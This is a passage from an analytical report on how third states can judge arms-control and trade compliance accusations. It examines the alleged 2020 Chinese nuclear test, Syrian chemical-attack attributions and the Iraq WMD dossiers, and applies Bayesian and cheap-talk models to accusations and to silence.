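The location is also uncertain. Seismologists normally locate an event by comparing arrival times at several stations. With only one station, they have to estimate the distance from the time between the compressional and shear waves, and the direction from the way the waves arrive. At 720 kilometres, an error of five degrees in the direction shifts the location by about 60 kilometres. Yeaw placed the explosion at Lop Nur, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) points out that the CTBTO's coordinates for both events are more than 100 kilometres from the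 test site. This distance weakens the American account but does not refute it, because NORSAR said that the position "cannot be tightly constrained".

Sources also disagree about what caused two jolts 12 seconds apart. According to an extract in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, the *Science* article *Alleged Chinese nuclear blast may reignite testing* (Stone, 2026) explained that an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can cause two closely spaced jolts, but so can ordinary earthquakes. Rombach favours the collapse and writes that the pattern matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining explosions. This goes well beyond what NORSAR and the CTBTO concluded. The CTBTO's estimated locations for the two events are also about 60 kilometres apart, whereas a cavity would collapse at the site of the explosion. The estimates may be inaccurate enough to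 allow a single location, but then they don't support the collapse theory either.

Better analysis of the old recordings might still help. The 500-tonne figure is for what the network can reliably identify in general, and it can identify smaller explosions at well-studied sites. Two experts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by the Arms Control Association, wrote in 2020 that comparing new signals with those of past explosions at known test sites may reveal explosions of a few tonnes. A 2026 preprint, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applies this kind of comparison to the data from that day. According to its abstract, an event may have been too weak for the network to detect, the CTBTO's data centre may have missed it, or there may have been no event.

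Osugi calls radioactive material the direct evidence of a nuclear explosion, and nobody has announced detecting any from this event. If the treaty were in force, the United States could have requested an on-site inspection to look for such evidence near the estimated location. The inspectors would have reported their findings, but the member states would still have had to judge what the event was.

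### How a cavity weakens the signal

Yeaw suggested a yield of about ten tonnes, which Ford says he calculated for an explosion "fully coupled in hard rock", meaning the device was packed tightly against the rock. Osugi gives NORSAR's estimate as 3 to 15 tonnes. The formulas from the old dispute over Soviet tests give similar results, with a magnitude of 2.75 corresponding to about 5 tonnes in the rock of Kazakhstan and about 18 in Nevada. These formulas are only a rough check, because seismologists fitted them to much larger explosions.

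The true yield would be larger if China had used decoupling, which means exploding the device in the middle of a large underground cavity. Most of the energy then raises the pressure of the gas in the cavity, and much less reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves. The strongest effect on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In 2012, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock.

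Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur geologically suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But the Arms Control Association notes that China conducted its earlier tests there in granite and other rock, so the lower decoupling factors seem more applicable.

The calculation is a multiplication:

true yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

An explosion that looks like 10 tonnes would really have been 200 tonnes with a factor of 20, or 400 tonnes with a factor of 40.

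| Apparent yield | No decoupling | Rock, factor 20 | Rock, factor 40 | Salt, factor 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 3 tonnes | 60 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

An analyst cannot tell from the magnitude alone whether to use the yield with or without decoupling. Rombach estimates 200 to 400 tonnes by assuming that China decoupled the explosion. He then argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear test, because legal experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. This is circular, since the high yield depends on the assumption that China was hiding a test. By Yeaw's own conversion, about five tonnes of conventional explosive could have produced the signal without decoupling.

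PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, says the possible errors include mistaking a conventional explosion or a legal experiment for a nuclear test. It adds that critics of the charge had cited a 1997 case in which the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test.

### The evidence outsiders could not see

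Ford argues that the American case cannot rest on seismic data alone, because DiNanno spoke of more than one test and of the yields China had planned, which no seismometer could have revealed. This inference is good, and it means outsiders could check only part of the case, perhaps the weaker part. When NPR asked Yeaw whether the United States had further intelligence, he declined to answer.

Ford finds the charge "highly credible". He knows the subject well but is not neutral. DiNanno used to work for him, and Ford has long argued that the United States should conduct small nuclear tests of its own. He also thinks the warnings of 2019 and 2020 make the new claim more believable. Those warnings show that the suspicions predate 2026, but they came from the same government and may have relied on the same sources.

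The official wording varied more than the published evidence did. On 17 February Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* reports that six days later in Geneva he called the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. On 29 April he told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that China "has even conducted yield-producing nuclear tests". Yeaw's (2026) *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* contains no evidence for this claim.

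According to UNITED24 Media, the *Washington Post* reported in March that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. The report broadened the accusation but did not corroborate it, because it described what the accusing government believed.

### China's denial and the allies' caution

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was fabricating a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. China's ambassador in Geneva repeated both points on 23 February and said China had never done anything to violate the treaty.

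The complaint about a pretext has some basis, because DiNanno raised the alleged Chinese test while explaining President Trump's October 2025 order for nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. But a government can have a political reason to publish a true charge.

China could make its denial easier to check. Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. Rombach adds that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. He thinks that if Beijing does not answer the charge openly, there will be strong grounds to conclude that the event was a secret test. His conclusion seems too strong, because China also keeps lawful activities secret, as Russia did in the missile dispute.

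American allies were careful in public. PISM reported on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation. American officials met repeatedly with partners, including Britain and France, and in May 2026 the three countries issued a joint statement. In the passage that Kimball quotes, they called for talks on confidence-building measures for test monitoring, "including increasing the ability to detect tests of any yield", but did not say that China tested a weapon in 2020. Britain and France may privately accept the American finding, but a third state cannot treat the passage as confirmation from either of them.

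Commentators in allied countries were less cautious. The Strategist's *Revelations of Chinese nuclear tests mark start of a new era*, published by an Australian policy institute, reported Yeaw as saying that the data was incompatible with anything other than a nuclear test. In his quoted words, he all but ruled out anything other than an explosion, but said only that the signal was "quite consistent" with a nuclear one. Readers who relied on the Strategist's account would have thought the seismic evidence was conclusive.

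In August 2026 Rombach urged Germany and Europe to assess the evidence independently. As with the Dutch letter on Russia's missile, the value of such an assessment to third states would depend on whether those making it had their own data.

On 9 October Kimball said that nobody had independently confirmed the accusation and that the available seismic data remained inconclusive. He proposed that the CTBTO or another independent body operate extra stations on or near the Chinese, Russian and American test sites, with those countries' consent. Stations closer to Lop Nur would record small events more clearly and locate them more accurately, so a similar future dispute might not depend on one recording from 720 kilometres away.

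## How do other governments' published assessments compare?

Several other governments have published assessments of single incidents, and some disclosed more than the State Department usually does in its annual report. The chemical attacks in Syria are the best comparison because Britain, the United States, France and Russia all issued their own judgments, and international inspectors later examined several of the same incidents.

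### Damascus, August 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets released sarin, a nerve agent, in opposition-held suburbs of Damascus known as the Ghouta. Syria's government said that someone had faked the attacks or that the rebels had carried them out.

The British assessment, the Joint Intelligence Committee's *Syria* (2013), is a letter to the prime minister dated 29 August with a page of judgments attached. The committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, thought it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. It argued mostly by elimination, reasoning that the rebels could not have mounted an attack on that scale, while the government had used chemical weapons on at least 14 earlier occasions. It also had a "limited but growing body of intelligence" on the government's responsibility but described none of it, so its central claim rates about level 2 on the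 disclosure scale. The committee acknowledged that it could not explain the motive, and saw "no obvious political or military trigger" for a larger attack while UN inspectors were in the country.

The American assessment followed a day later and was more specific. According to the White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), Syrian chemical weapons personnel had worked in the suburb of Adra from 18 August until early on 21 August, near a site used for mixing sarin. Satellites had detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first social media report of a chemical attack. American intelligence had also intercepted communications in which a senior official confirmed the use of chemical weapons and worried that the UN inspectors would find evidence. The White House published a map but no satellite image, launch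 coordinates or transcript, which puts the assessment at level 3. It gave its classified findings to Congress and "key international partners", so most third states had only the public text.

The two governments also gave different death tolls. The United States counted 1,429 dead, about four times Britain's "at least 350". The figures are compatible because Britain gave only a minimum, but neither government explained its method, so readers could not tell why close allies differed so much. Their agreement on who was responsible was weaker evidence than two independent findings would have been, because the British committee had worked "in concert" with American intelligence.

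In *Disappointing Syria Documents* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), the weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis agreed that a Syrian military unit had most likely carried out the attack. But he found "very little new evidence" in either text and complained that neither named the unit. He thought both governments had failed to grasp how little the public trusted them after the invasion of Iraq.

United Nations inspectors were already in Damascus to look into earlier allegations, and between 26 and 29 August they visited three of the affected suburbs, two of which the White House had named. In their final report, issued in December, they cited "clear and convincing evidence" of a relatively large chemical attack (United Nations, 2013). They had found sarin in surface-to-surface rockets, in the ground nearby, and in the blood and urine of patients. Their task was to establish whether anyone had used chemical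 weapons, so they confirmed the agent, the type of weapon and the place but left it to the governments to say who was responsible.

Britain's figure of 14 earlier attacks is much harder to check. The committee claimed "the highest possible level of certainty" for it, but as The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* pointed out, Britain had not laid out the evidence. Governments had reported to the UN 12 incidents that took place before the Ghouta attack. The inspectors had enough credible information to investigate three of them, and found evidence of chemical weapons in two. The British figure could still be right, because the inspectors required strong evidence and could not reach most sites. But outsiders could not compare the two lists, since Britain never said which 14 attacks it meant.

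### Two accusations over Khan al-Assal

One of those two incidents took place on 19 March 2013 at Khan al-Assal, a government-held area near Aleppo. Many of the victims were civilians and government soldiers. The United States told the UN in June that the Syrian government had used sarin there. In July Russia submitted a report blaming the rebels.

In *Press statement by H.E. Ambassador Vitaly Churkin*, Churkin, the Russian ambassador to the UN, said that Russian experts had collected samples at the point of impact instead of receiving them through third parties, and that a Russian laboratory certified by the OPCW had found sarin in them. He said that neither the sarin nor the projectile was industrially made, and that the absence of chemical stabilisers showed that the sarin was fairly fresh. He identified the projectile as a Basha'ir-3, which he said a rebel brigade had been producing since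 February.

Churkin's summary would rate level 3. Dawn's *Russia hands over chemical attack evidence to UN* gives the length of the report behind it as 80 pages, while The Real News Network's *Russia says it's compiled 100-page report blaming Syrian rebels* gives it as 100 and adds that Russia did not release it. Churkin's argument also has a gap, because crude manufacture suggests that a weapon did not come from a state factory but does not identify who fired it. A month later, at Saraqib, a source close to the opposition described improvised munitions falling from a helicopter, and France maintained that only the government had helicopters.

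The UN inspectors read the Russian report but could not verify the chain of custody, the record of who had held each sample and when, for its samples or for those France had submitted from Saraqib. At Khan al-Assal they could not visit the site, and the blood they took from two survivors months later showed no trace of a nerve agent. From interviews and hospital records they concluded that a mass poisoning had occurred and that the information corroborated the use of chemical weapons, but they could not verify the release or say who was behind it. Outsiders with two opposing national assessments therefore learned little more than that someone had used sarin, which Washington and Moscow already agreed on.

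### France's chemical argument

On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun killed more than 80 people. Three weeks later, the French Foreign Ministry's *National evaluation* (2017) argued from chemical evidence that the Syrian government was responsible.

The argument depends on how Syria made sarin. Syrian forces mainly used it in "binary" form, mixing two ingredients shortly before use. One is isopropanol, a common alcohol, and the other is methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), which is specialised and hard to produce. The reaction also generates acid, which degrades the sarin. According to French intelligence, the Syrian government's research centre added hexamine to absorb the acid. The process leaves a by-product called DIMP.

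France said it knew this sarin recipe partly from an unexploded grenade. A helicopter had dropped three objects on Saraqib on 29 April 2013, and the third did not explode. The grenade contained about 100 millilitres of sarin, roughly 60 percent pure, along with hexamine, DF and DIMP. French experts then found sarin, hexamine and DIMP in samples from an impact point at Khan Sheikhoun. They concluded that both batches were made by the same process, and the French foreign minister called the method "the signature of the regime", as VOA reported.

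The ministry published photographs of the munitions, an X-ray of the grenade and a list of the compounds in each sample. It did not publish the laboratory data, but chemists with their own samples could look for the same compounds, so this part of the case comes close to level 4. The rest of the case is much less open, because the ministry gave no evidence for its claims that a Su-22 bomber from the Shayrat airbase had launched up to six strikes around the town and that only President Assad and his inner circle could order a chemical attack.

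Al-Bab's *Syria's hexamine* (2017), a commentary written the day after the French paper appeared, prematurely concluded that the paper proved Syrian responsibility beyond reasonable doubt. DIMP shows which ingredients the maker used, but anyone following the same synthesis route would produce it. Hexamine also has ordinary uses, including in fuel tablets and explosives, so finding some in a bomb crater proves little by itself. The conclusion follows only if nobody else put hexamine in sarin, and readers had to trust French intelligence on that point.

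The evidence from the grenade was also weak. The French ministry overstated the UN's support when it wrote that in December 2013 the UN had confirmed its analysis of the Saraqib attack. UN inspectors observed the autopsy of a woman who died and found signs of sarin in her organs. But they could not verify France's environmental samples, obtained no first-hand information on the munitions, and could not establish a link between the woman and the site.

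The published detail also led to a public mistake. In *The French Intelligence Report of April 26 2017 Contradicts Allegations*, Postol (2017), an emeritus professor at MIT, argued that the French and American governments had placed the same attack about 30 miles apart. He had mistaken the report's passage about Saraqib in 2013 for an account of the 2017 attack. Anyone could find the error by checking the published report, which would have been impossible had it been secret.

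### What the investigators found

Syria tested samples from the crater. According to Al-Bab's *Syria agrees sarin was used* (2017), Syria's results broadly matched the OPCW's, and both found sarin, DIMP and hexamine in the soil. Syria nevertheless dismissed the OPCW's report (2017), which concluded that many people had been exposed to "sarin or a sarin-like substance" and left the question of responsibility to a separate body.

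The UN Security Council set up the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Mechanism's *Seventh report*, issued in October 2017, contains a better chemical argument than the French one. The OPCW had kept samples of the DF when it removed Syria's declared stockpile in 2014, and the Mechanism had a laboratory compare five of them with the material from Khan Sheikhoun.

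All of them contained the same impurity, phosphorus hexafluoride. In experiments, this impurity formed when DF was made with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas whose use requires considerable skill and something like a chemical plant. It did not form with another common reagent or during long storage, and distillation did not remove it. Two of the five stockpile samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When the laboratory made binary sarin from such DF, two more kinds of impurity appeared, and both were present at Khan Sheikhoun. The panel concluded that the DF had "very likely" come from Syria.

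The panel's comparison was stronger than the hexamine argument because it matched the sarin against Syria's own stock, while France had used a grenade that it attributed to Syria. The panel could do this only because the earlier inspections and removal had provided reference samples, which a national intelligence service would have struggled to obtain in any other way.

The panel cautioned that the chemistry showed where the ingredient came from but not who had released the sarin, so it relied on other evidence to determine responsibility. Experts judged that a heavy object falling at high speed had most likely made the crater, and matched a filler cap found there to Syrian chemical bombs. The panel also found that a Syrian aircraft had been in the immediate vicinity at the time. Taking the evidence together, it was "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible.

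The panel's case had some gaps. The investigators did not visit the town, and someone had filled the crater with concrete. Nobody had kept a chain of custody for the bomb fragments. Hospital records showed 57 patients admitted before the attack, and the panel did not investigate whether this was staging or bad record-keeping in the chaos. The panel published these problems and explained why it thought they did not change the result. None of the four governments did as much with the weak points in their own evidence.

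The record of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism on other attacks also suggests that it was not simply repeating Western accusations. According to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*, the mechanism attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to a non-state group. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of its mandate in November 2017.

The panel's chemical findings supported France's conclusion but neither supported nor refuted the Russian claim about Khan al-Assal. If the Khan al-Assal samples lacked a stabiliser, then by the French reasoning that would be evidence that the Syrian government did not make the agent. But Russia had not published the laboratory results, so independent chemists could not check the claim.

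### Iraq's weapons

Much of the distrust that Lewis described came from two 2002 documents, a British dossier on Iraq's weapons published in September and a CIA white paper published in October. Both stated that Iraq had active chemical and biological weapons programmes. After the invasion of March 2003, searchers found no such weapons, and official inquiries in both countries compared the public documents with the secret assessments.

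| | Secret text | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| US, biological weapons | "We judge that all key aspects" of the programme are active | The same sentence without "We judge that" |
| US, chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the four agents |
| US, chemical stockpile | "we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile" | Left out |
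| Britain, chemical and biological work | Officials "know little" about this work "since late 1998" | Intelligence "builds our understanding of Iraq's capabilities" |

The first American example comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, and the second from the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The drafters kept one hedge in the second example, but it covered only which agents Iraq was making, so readers could no longer tell that the production itself was an inference. The line about the stockpile appears in an article reposted by the Global Policy Forum, which also quotes the committee's conclusion that the white paper "misrepresented" the agencies' judgments to the public. Salon (2004) reported the British example, which comes from a draft assessment dated 9 September, about two weeks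 before the dossier came out.

The best-known British claim was that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. An inquiry under Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, found the claim unclear and thought it should not have appeared in that form. PBS NewsHour (2004) reported that Butler suspected it had been included because it was "eye-catching". Butler called the omission of the intelligence committee's warnings a "serious weakness", according to RFE/RL (2004), but found no deliberate distortion.

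*Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of the later Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes Butler's observation that the dossier's judgments went to "(although not beyond) the outer limits of the intelligence available". Officials who regularly read the secret assessments would have seen and allowed for the warnings in them, but the public could not know that those warnings existed. A published assessment can therefore mislead outsiders, including foreign readers, even when its drafters believe every sentence.

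The judgments would still have been wrong with the caveats restored. The white paper was supposed to summarise a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of the American intelligence agencies. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, Arms Control Association, 2004) reports that the Senate committee found the estimate's main judgments overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. It also reports that in Britain, Butler's team blamed over-reliance on human sources whom the Secret Intelligence Service had not properly checked. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) later compared the prewar claims with what searchers found in Iraq, and most of the central claims did not match. A reader of the full secret texts would have been less certain, but would probably still have expected to find weapons.

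It was also a bad sign that the white paper was begun before the estimate it supposedly summarised. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, found a draft of the paper from July 2002, but Congress did not ask for the estimate until September.

UN inspections gave outsiders one good check on the American and British papers before the war. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited sites that the two governments had named. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He was right, and the governments that gave more weight to his findings than to the papers judged the nuclear question better.

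Britain afterwards began putting a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence on the front page of every Joint Intelligence Committee assessment, according to the *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* chapter. The published 2013 letter on Syria has no such box, although the committee's candour about the motive serves a similar purpose. The reform has mainly helped officials who can read the secret assessments.

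### Trade reports in both directions

The United States and China also report on each other's compliance with trade rules. The US Trade Representative has reported to Congress every year since 2002 on how China keeps the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. China's commerce ministry began publishing reports on American compliance in August 2023. Neither government examines its own conduct in these reports, whereas the State Department has to include at least a brief assessment of the United States.

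Both sides can cite far more public evidence than an arms control report usually contains. American officials cite Chinese laws, industrial plans and subsidies, and collect public comments from companies. Chinese officials point to American tariffs, export controls and subsidies for chips and clean energy. Anyone can read these measures, so most of this evidence is at level 4, and the two governments argue mainly about what the rules allow. The American claim that Chinese officials pressure foreign firms to hand over technology is harder to test, because officials can apply such pressure orally and firms may stay silent for fear of retaliation.

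The American and Chinese reports are both hostile in tone. The early American reports credited China with reforms, but in January 2018 the Trade Representative concluded that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry into the WTO on the terms agreed. The Chinese ministry accuses the United States of undermining the trading system and applying double standards to subsidies. Each government uses its report to argue its own case, so the report is likely to leave out evidence that helps the other.

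Other WTO members can also assess compliance by bringing a dispute themselves, joining one as third parties, questioning the United States and China at regular reviews of their trade policies, and consulting their own customs data. In September 2020 a WTO panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules, and in August 2023 another found that Chinese duties imposed in retaliation for American steel and aluminium tariffs did too. The losing side appealed each time to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The rulings are therefore not binding, but any government that wants an independent opinion can still read the panels' published reasoning.

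The panels examine only some of the two governments' allegations. Many American complaints concern the Chinese state's role in the economy as a whole, which WTO rules cover only in part. On these claims, other members have two opposing national reports and no ruling, much as they did over Khan al-Assal.

### Reports that seldom accuse anyone

Germany's government sends its parliament an annual report on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. The report mainly covers treaties, negotiations and German policy, but also describes other countries' armed forces. The government criticises other states in it, especially Russia, but generally relies on conclusions that NATO or an international inspectorate has already reached. The report has no equivalent of the State Department's graded findings. A third state can use it to see which accusations a well-informed ally is willing to repeat,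 but will rarely find new evidence in it.

China's most recent white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, contains even fewer judgments on particular states. The paper presents China's policies, including its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and describes the country as a responsible party to its treaties. It criticises missile defences and the deployment of missiles abroad, mostly without naming the United States. These criticisms concern policy and do not show which treaty provisions China thinks the United States has broken. The paper also omits the size of China's nuclear arsenal, so outsiders cannot use it to check Beijing's claim that it keeps its forces to a minimum.

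### The assessments side by side

| Author and date | Subject | Evidence disclosed | Later corroboration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2002 | Iraq's weapons | Named sites, but key warnings omitted (level 3) | None for the main claims | Wrong |
| United States, 2002 | Iraq's weapons | Named sites, but estimates presented as facts (level 3) | None for the main claims | Wrong |
| Britain, 2013 | Ghouta attack | Argument by elimination, no details of 14 earlier attacks (level 2) | UN confirmed the use of sarin | UN named no culprit |
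| United States, 2013 | Ghouta attack | Places, times and described intercepts (level 3) | UN confirmed sarin, rockets and two of the places | UN named no culprit |
| Russia, 2013 | Khan al-Assal attack | A named projectile; full report unpublished (level 3) | UN found signs of chemical weapons use | Responsibility unresolved |
| France, 2017 | Khan Sheikhoun attack | Compounds, photographs and an X-ray (about level 4) | Syria's own tests; the UN panel's study of its stockpile | Panel held Syria responsible |
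| US Trade Representative, yearly | China's WTO compliance | Chinese laws and policies (mostly level 4) | Some panel rulings against China | Wider complaints untested |
| China's commerce ministry, since 2023 | US WTO compliance | American laws and tariffs (mostly level 4) | Some panel rulings against the United States | Key rulings stuck on appeal |
| Germany, yearly | Arms control in general | Mostly other bodies' findings | Depends on the body cited | Few independent accusations |
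| China, 2025 | Arms control in general | Chinese policy, no warhead numbers | Little to test | No formal findings |

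## What should a third state infer from an accusation or from silence?

Most of the time, third states have no accusation to judge, and when they do, usually nobody has tested it yet. They can assess both situations with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, by comparing how likely the evidence would be if a violation had occurred with how likely it would be if none had. If officials would make the same accusation either way, it should not change a third state's estimate of whether a violation occurred. Silence is reassuring only to the extent that officials would have reported a real violation.

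### A worked example

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a psychology paper on what people conclude when a source declines to answer, write the rule in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there is a violation, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of a violation unchanged.

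The figures in this section's calculations are illustrative. Suppose a third state initially thinks there is a 10% chance that one party is violating an agreement. The other party publicly reports 60% of real violations and makes a false accusation in 5% of the cases where there is no violation. In 1,000 such cases there would be 100 violations, and the other party would report 60 of them. It would also wrongly report 45 of the 900 cases without a violation. That makes 105 accusations, of which 60 are correct, so an accusation raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 57%. The other party is silent in the remaining 895 cases, 40 of which contain a violation, so silence lowers the probability from 10% to 4.5%.

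Using odds gives the same answer. The odds start at 1 to 9, and an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 60 divided by 5, or 12, which raises them to 12 to 9.

| Real violations reported | False accusations | Probability after an accusation | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 15% | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |

Even in the first row, the accuser is wrong in more than four cases out of ten, because compliance is so much more common than violation that even a small error rate produces many false charges. The result also depends heavily on how likely a government thought a violation was before the accusation. A government that put the chance at 30% would raise it to 84%, and one that put it at 1% would raise it to 11%. A wary ally and a friendly non-aligned state can therefore disagree about the same report even if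 both read it honestly.

An independent check of the accusation helps a great deal. If the check is five times as likely to be positive when there is a violation as when there is none, a positive result multiplies the odds of a violation by five and raises its probability from 57% to 87%. This assumes that the check's errors are independent of the accuser's. An ally's endorsement out of loyalty would leave the probability at 57%.

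A third state can easily overrate a long silence. If each annual report were an independent chance to expose a violation, five silent years would lower the probability of a violation from 10% to about 0.15%. But if officials missed a violation in the first year because it was well hidden, or kept quiet to protect an informant, the same reason will probably apply in the second. In the extreme case, the probability falls to 4.5% after the first silent year and stays there however many more pass.

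### Detection, secrecy and the cost of error

The 60% reporting rate is the share of violations a government detects multiplied by the share of those it publishes. For example, it might detect 80% and publish three-quarters of those. The rate would fall to 15% if the government detected only 20% and still published three-quarters, or if it still detected 80% but published just under one in five. A third state should infer the same thing from silence in both cases, but its position is worse in the second, because the other government knows about most violations and can protect itself.

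The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that governments often want to reveal intelligence about violations but hold back for fear of exposing sources and methods. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, distinguishes two effects of disclosure. The "incrimination benefit" is what a government gains by showing that another state broke the rules, and the "adaptation cost" is the harm it suffers when others learn how it was watching and change their behaviour. Germany suffered this harm in the 1990s when it released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, after which Serbian leaders were able to go back and scatter the evidence. Leaving out sensitive details reduces the harm but makes the accusation less believable, because governments have reasons to lie.

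A draft chapter of Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* describes one case in which the United States withheld intelligence and one in which it published it. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against the programme, but they withheld what they knew. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy published the photographs of Soviet missiles. A CIA memo of 1963 concluded that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

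A state loses little by publishing evidence of a breach if the target already knows how the evidence was collected or cannot counter the method. So silence should be stronger evidence of compliance where ordinary satellite pictures would reveal a breach than where the only evidence would come from an informant or a tapped line.

A government that wants to embarrass a rival will publish more of the true cases it finds, but it will also be tempted to publish weak ones. The risk of being caught in an error discourages weak accusations, though it may also lead officials to withhold a correct finding that they cannot prove. That risk is small when outsiders have no way to check the accusations.

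Past mistakes can also make accurate accusations less persuasive. In Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, written during Trump's first term, Carnegie and Carson observe that the choice between protecting sources and persuading others is sharper for governments with a recent record of misleading claims, as Washington had after Iraq. The administration had just released a surveillance video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a tanker. Even allies questioned it, because the images were ambiguous and nothing corroborated the American interpretation.

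### When an accusation is cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. A finding at level 1 on the disclosure scale comes close to this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. A sender that wants something different from the receiver divides the possibilities into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more informative the messages can be.

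Suppose, for example, that violations vary in seriousness from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A third state wants its response to match the seriousness, while the accuser always wants a response 10 points harsher, and each dislikes missing its target equally in either direction. The accuser can then use at most two labels credibly, "minor" for anything below 30 and "serious" for anything above. The third state responds at the middle of each range, which is 15 for "minor" and 65 for "serious". For a violation of exactly 30, the accuser wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both, so it prefers the "minor" label for anything less serious and the "serious" label for anything more serious. With more than two labels, the accuser would sometimes choose a harsher one than the facts justified, so the third state could not rely on them. If the accuser wants a response 25 or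 more points harsher, the third state should ignore even the two labels.

The American report grades cases as "violation" or "concern" by certainty, not seriousness. Officials who want a strong response still have a reason to move a case from "concern" to "violation".

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* cover the extreme cases. A sender and receiver with the same interests can communicate fully. If their interests are completely opposed, or if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, the receiver learns nothing from what the sender says. The last row of the table shows this second case, in which an accusation leaves the probability at 10%.

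A third state should compare its own interests with the accuser's. Hostility between the accuser and the accused matters less by itself. An accuser that would also be harmed by an overreaction, for example by losing trade, is more believable than one that would benefit from any breach in relations. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk can be credible but does not generally lead to efficient results.

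Most published findings are not pure cheap talk, because they contain some evidence and their publishers have a reputation to lose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. The disclosure scale is similar, and the higher a finding is on it, the less the third state needs to know why the accuser published it.

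### When silence amounts to a confession

If a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, its silence may reveal everything it withholds. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) uses firms to explain this classic argument, known as unravelling. The firm with the best news publishes it, so the public concludes that a silent firm does not have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to publish too, and the same reasoning applies to each firm after it. Only the firm with the worst news gains nothing by publishing, so the public can infer that a silent firm has the worst news.

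A third state can infer that a state refusing an inspection is cheating only when everyone knows that a complying state would have proof of its compliance and could release it freely. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with a seller whose quality test occasionally gives no clear result. A seller with a bad result can stay silent, and buyers cannot tell whether the test went badly or was inconclusive.

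The inference from silence depends heavily on how many complying states can prove their compliance. Suppose again that the chance of a violation is 10%. If every complying state could publish a proof and did so, a silent state would certainly be a violator. If only half of them could, a silent state would have an 18% chance of being a violator, because in every 1,000 states, 450 complying ones would be silent along with the 100 violators. In practice, many complying states cannot publish a proof without exposing lawful military secrets.

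Governments also withhold good news about their rivals. Carnegie and Carson recall that before the 1960 election, President Eisenhower had U-2 spy plane photographs showing that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. He chose not to reveal them, and Americans went on worrying about a "missile gap".

### The author is a party to the agreement

Third states need assurance about both parties, but a party's report is informative mainly about the other party. The United States, for example, has long found itself in compliance. If officials would publish the same self-assessment whether or not it was true, it gives third states no evidence either way about US compliance.

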